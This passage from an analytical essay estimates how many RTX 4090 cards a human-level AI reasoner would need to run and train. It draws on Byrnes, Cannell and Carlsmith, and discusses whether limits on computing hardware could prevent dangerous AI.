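The second problem Cannell raises is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. An RTX 4090 can do about 10^14 operations a second but can fetch only 10^12 bytes a second. If every operation needs a new one-byte number from memory, the card is idle 99% of the time, and matching the brain takes 100 cards. This problem is worst for a single AI on a home computer, because a data centre running many copies of the same AI can fetch each number once and use it for all of them.

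Byrnes answered that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests. His first estimate was at most 10 gigabytes, or about 100 bits a second for 25 years. The card could then read all the AI's stored information 100 times a second. He thinks the brain has many more synapses than this information would need partly because it has to learn the same thing in many places. Each small patch of visual cortex seems to learn separately how to detect edges, while a computer program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. He had no equally good explanation for the rest of the cortex.

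Cannell replied that the amount of information isn't what matters, because a compact store usually takes more computation to use. The program has to work through all of a compact store to answer any question, while a larger one can be laid out so that the program looks up only the part it needs. By this reasoning, the AI Byrnes proposes could use less memory only by doing more computation.

Byrnes tested this against GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex does the same kind of work as GPT-3 and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that tenth uses about 3 × 10^12 operations per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11, or ten times less. Cannell thought the two were about equal, because GPT-3's figure should be more than twice as high and the brain's might be ten times lower. He added that the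 brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3.

Neither version supports the idea that compact storage needs far more computation, at least for language. But both equate one step of GPT-3 with a human thought, and GPT-3 couldn't do research, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how much computation a scientist's thoughts take.

Storing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses takes 68 terabytes. A computer engineer who designs systems for running AI estimated that about 17 of the leading data-centre cards would supply enough arithmetic, but that holding the synapses would take about 960 cards of an older model. Leaving out parts of the brain reduces the memory needed, but a reasoner that kept 8% of the synapses would still need about 5 terabytes, and an RTX 4090 gaming card has only 24 gigabytes. If a machine does need to store something for every synapse,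 it would not fit on a gaming card even with every plausible part of the brain left out.

Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's criticism of a draft, and in June 2024 he added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even compressed, that could be 3 gigabytes or more, so Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. He had also confused the amount of useful information in a brain with its storage capacity. A brain may keep track of an enormous number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up, and it needs room for all of them in order to learn.

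Byrnes kept his 75%, because he thinks a running AI would seldom need the unlikely hypotheses. But 100 gigabytes is four times what the card can hold, so the AI would have to keep most of its knowledge in the computer's slower main memory and fetch it when needed. He argues that people do something similar, since they often can't recall a thing until something reminds them of it.

### Working out the saving

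Carlsmith's estimates for the whole brain can be combined with the anatomical shares. The broadest count gave reasoning 49% of the brain, and the narrowest gave it only part of the prefrontal cortex, with 1.4% of the neurons. If software is as efficient as the brain, the saving is between

1 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2 times, and

1 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 70 times.

If a whole brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the reasoner would need between 1.4 × 10^13 and 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The table converts this estimate and the two ends of Carlsmith's range into RTX 4090s. The 8% column uses the narrowest region's share of the brain's weight.

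| Whole brain, FLOP/s | Cards for a whole brain | Cards for 49% | Cards for 8% | Cards for 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^15 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 1,200 | 590 | 96 | 17 |

These figures count only arithmetic, so they leave out the memory problems that Cannell raised.

The choice of row matters much more than the choice of column, because the two ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000, while the largest and smallest anatomical savings differ by a factor of only 35. Together they give a range from 1.4 × 10^11 to 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or a factor of 350,000. Even if neuroscientists established exactly which parts of the brain a scientist needs, the estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

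The 70-fold saving is also hard to defend. Carlsmith's range comes from counting signals at synapses, so a region's share of the brain should be measured in synapses, not neurons. Weight is a better proxy for synapse count than neuron count is, and by weight the narrowest region gives a saving of about 12-fold. Even this assumes that the region can reason by itself, although people with damage elsewhere in the brain can have trouble reasoning.

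The starting figure could also lie outside the range. Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10% that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. One reason to allow for higher figures is that neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling up from those networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain. But the networks may use far more computation than the job requires, and Carlsmith gives them little weight. On balance, he finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

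He also points out that studying the brain can show how much computation is enough, but not the minimum needed. Counting the bricks in an old bridge can show that 100,000 are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

The efficiency of software, *e*, is at least as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's computation. Byrnes thinks a good program could be about 100 times as efficient as an imitation of neurons. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, adjusted in the opposite direction when she estimated the computation needed for training. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she multiplied the brain's computation by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains. The two guesses differ by a factor of 100,000.

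### Training takes longer than running

All these figures are for running a finished AI. An AI that learns as a person does, at human speed, would need 20 years to accumulate 20 years of experience, even on a card as powerful as a brain. To shorten that, its developers would have to use more cards or a program that learns faster.

Byrnes noticed an enormous gap between two ways of estimating the cost of training. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as that engineer's brain does in a year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, put the same ratio at several hundred million. With a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, the first ratio gives 6 × 10^23 operations for training. A year of running takes about 3 × 10^22 operations, so the second ratio gives

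3 × 10^22 × 300 million ≈ 10^31 operations.

Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap, which is far larger than any saving from anatomy.

In *Foom & Doom 1* he went further and guessed that one gaming card could train such an AI from scratch as well as run it. If the AI needs 10^14 FLOP/s, his upper limit, the card would take about 24 years to process 20 years of experience. If it needs 100 times less, as he suspects, the card would take about three months.

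This prediction depends on someone discovering a new kind of algorithm, because Byrnes doesn't believe that language models will ever become capable enough. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In the same essay, he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite large rewards. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The proof doesn't meet Byrnes's test, but it is a reason to take language models more seriously than he did, and developers train the leading ones in large data centres.

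Leaving out sight and movement reduces the computing needed for training only if the machine can learn to reason from text. If it has to see and handle things before it can reason, its developers can remove the parts it doesn't need only after it has learned.

### Limits on hardware

Some people hope to prevent dangerous AI by limiting the computing power available to train it, run it, or both. If a planning and scientific AI needs 2 or 70 times less computing power than a whole brain, that saving affects whether a limit would stop it only if the limit lies between the two amounts.

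Suppose governments monitor every group of more than ten RTX 4090s, or the equivalent. If a brain's worth of computation is 10^15 FLOP/s, a whole brain needs 12 cards and the rule covers it, but a reasoner that needs half as much computation would use six cards and not be covered. At 10^13 FLOP/s, even a whole brain fits on one card, so the rule covers neither. At 10^17 FLOP/s, even a reasoner that needs only a seventieth of the brain's computation would use 17 cards, so the rule covers it. A threshold of 100 cards would not cover that reasoner, but it would still cover one that needs half the brain's computation.

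Byrnes makes a similar point about his own estimate. Whether one gaming card is just enough for AGI or far more than enough, he argues, the technology will be too widespread to control without something like totalitarian surveillance. By early 2023, customers had bought about 130,000 of these cards, mostly for home computers.

The saving also matters less as costs fall. In 2018 Christiano suggested that the cost of AI might halve every six to twelve months. At that rate, a twofold saving brings a small reasoner within someone's budget six months to a year sooner. A 70-fold saving equals about six halvings, or three to six years. That could matter a great deal to a government trying to gain time, but it wouldn't make a permanent limit work.

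A hardware limit would have to be extremely strict to rule out AGI with certainty. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI* considers computers with 64 to 512 kilobytes of memory, and suggests it should be possible to prove that even the largest of these can't use language fluently. An RTX 4090 has nearly 50,000 times as much memory as the largest. Nobody has such a proof for ordinary modern computers, and a 70-fold saving is too small to affect the question.

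Limits on training AI could still work when limits on running it would fail, as long as training takes a large data centre. Byrnes expects this protection to be temporary. He argues that someone will eventually leak or steal a trained AI's parameters, and that adapting the AI for a harmful purpose takes much less computation than training it did. If so, who can use the stolen copy depends on how much computing power it needs to run, and many more people could run a small reasoner than software that needs as much computation as a whole brain. If training also takes only one card, he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to do it, and thinks that knowing what runs in the big data centres would then help only slightly.

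Larger computers would presumably still run more capable AIs, which could keep responsible organisations with big data centres ahead of careless people with gaming cards. Byrnes doubts that this lead would be enough protection. A few AIs that can do original science might be able to design a pandemic, and he doesn't expect the organisations with better AIs to make the world safe against that in time.

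The saving also affects how many copies a given amount of hardware can run. If a whole brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and counting only arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 RTX 4090s could run about 8,300 whole-brain AIs. It could run about 17,000 reasoners with a saving of 2 times, or about 590,000 with a saving of 70 times. The difference matters for dangers that depend on having many copies, such as an AI workforce that does research much faster than people can. It matters little for the danger of an engineered pandemic if one or a few copies are enough to design it.
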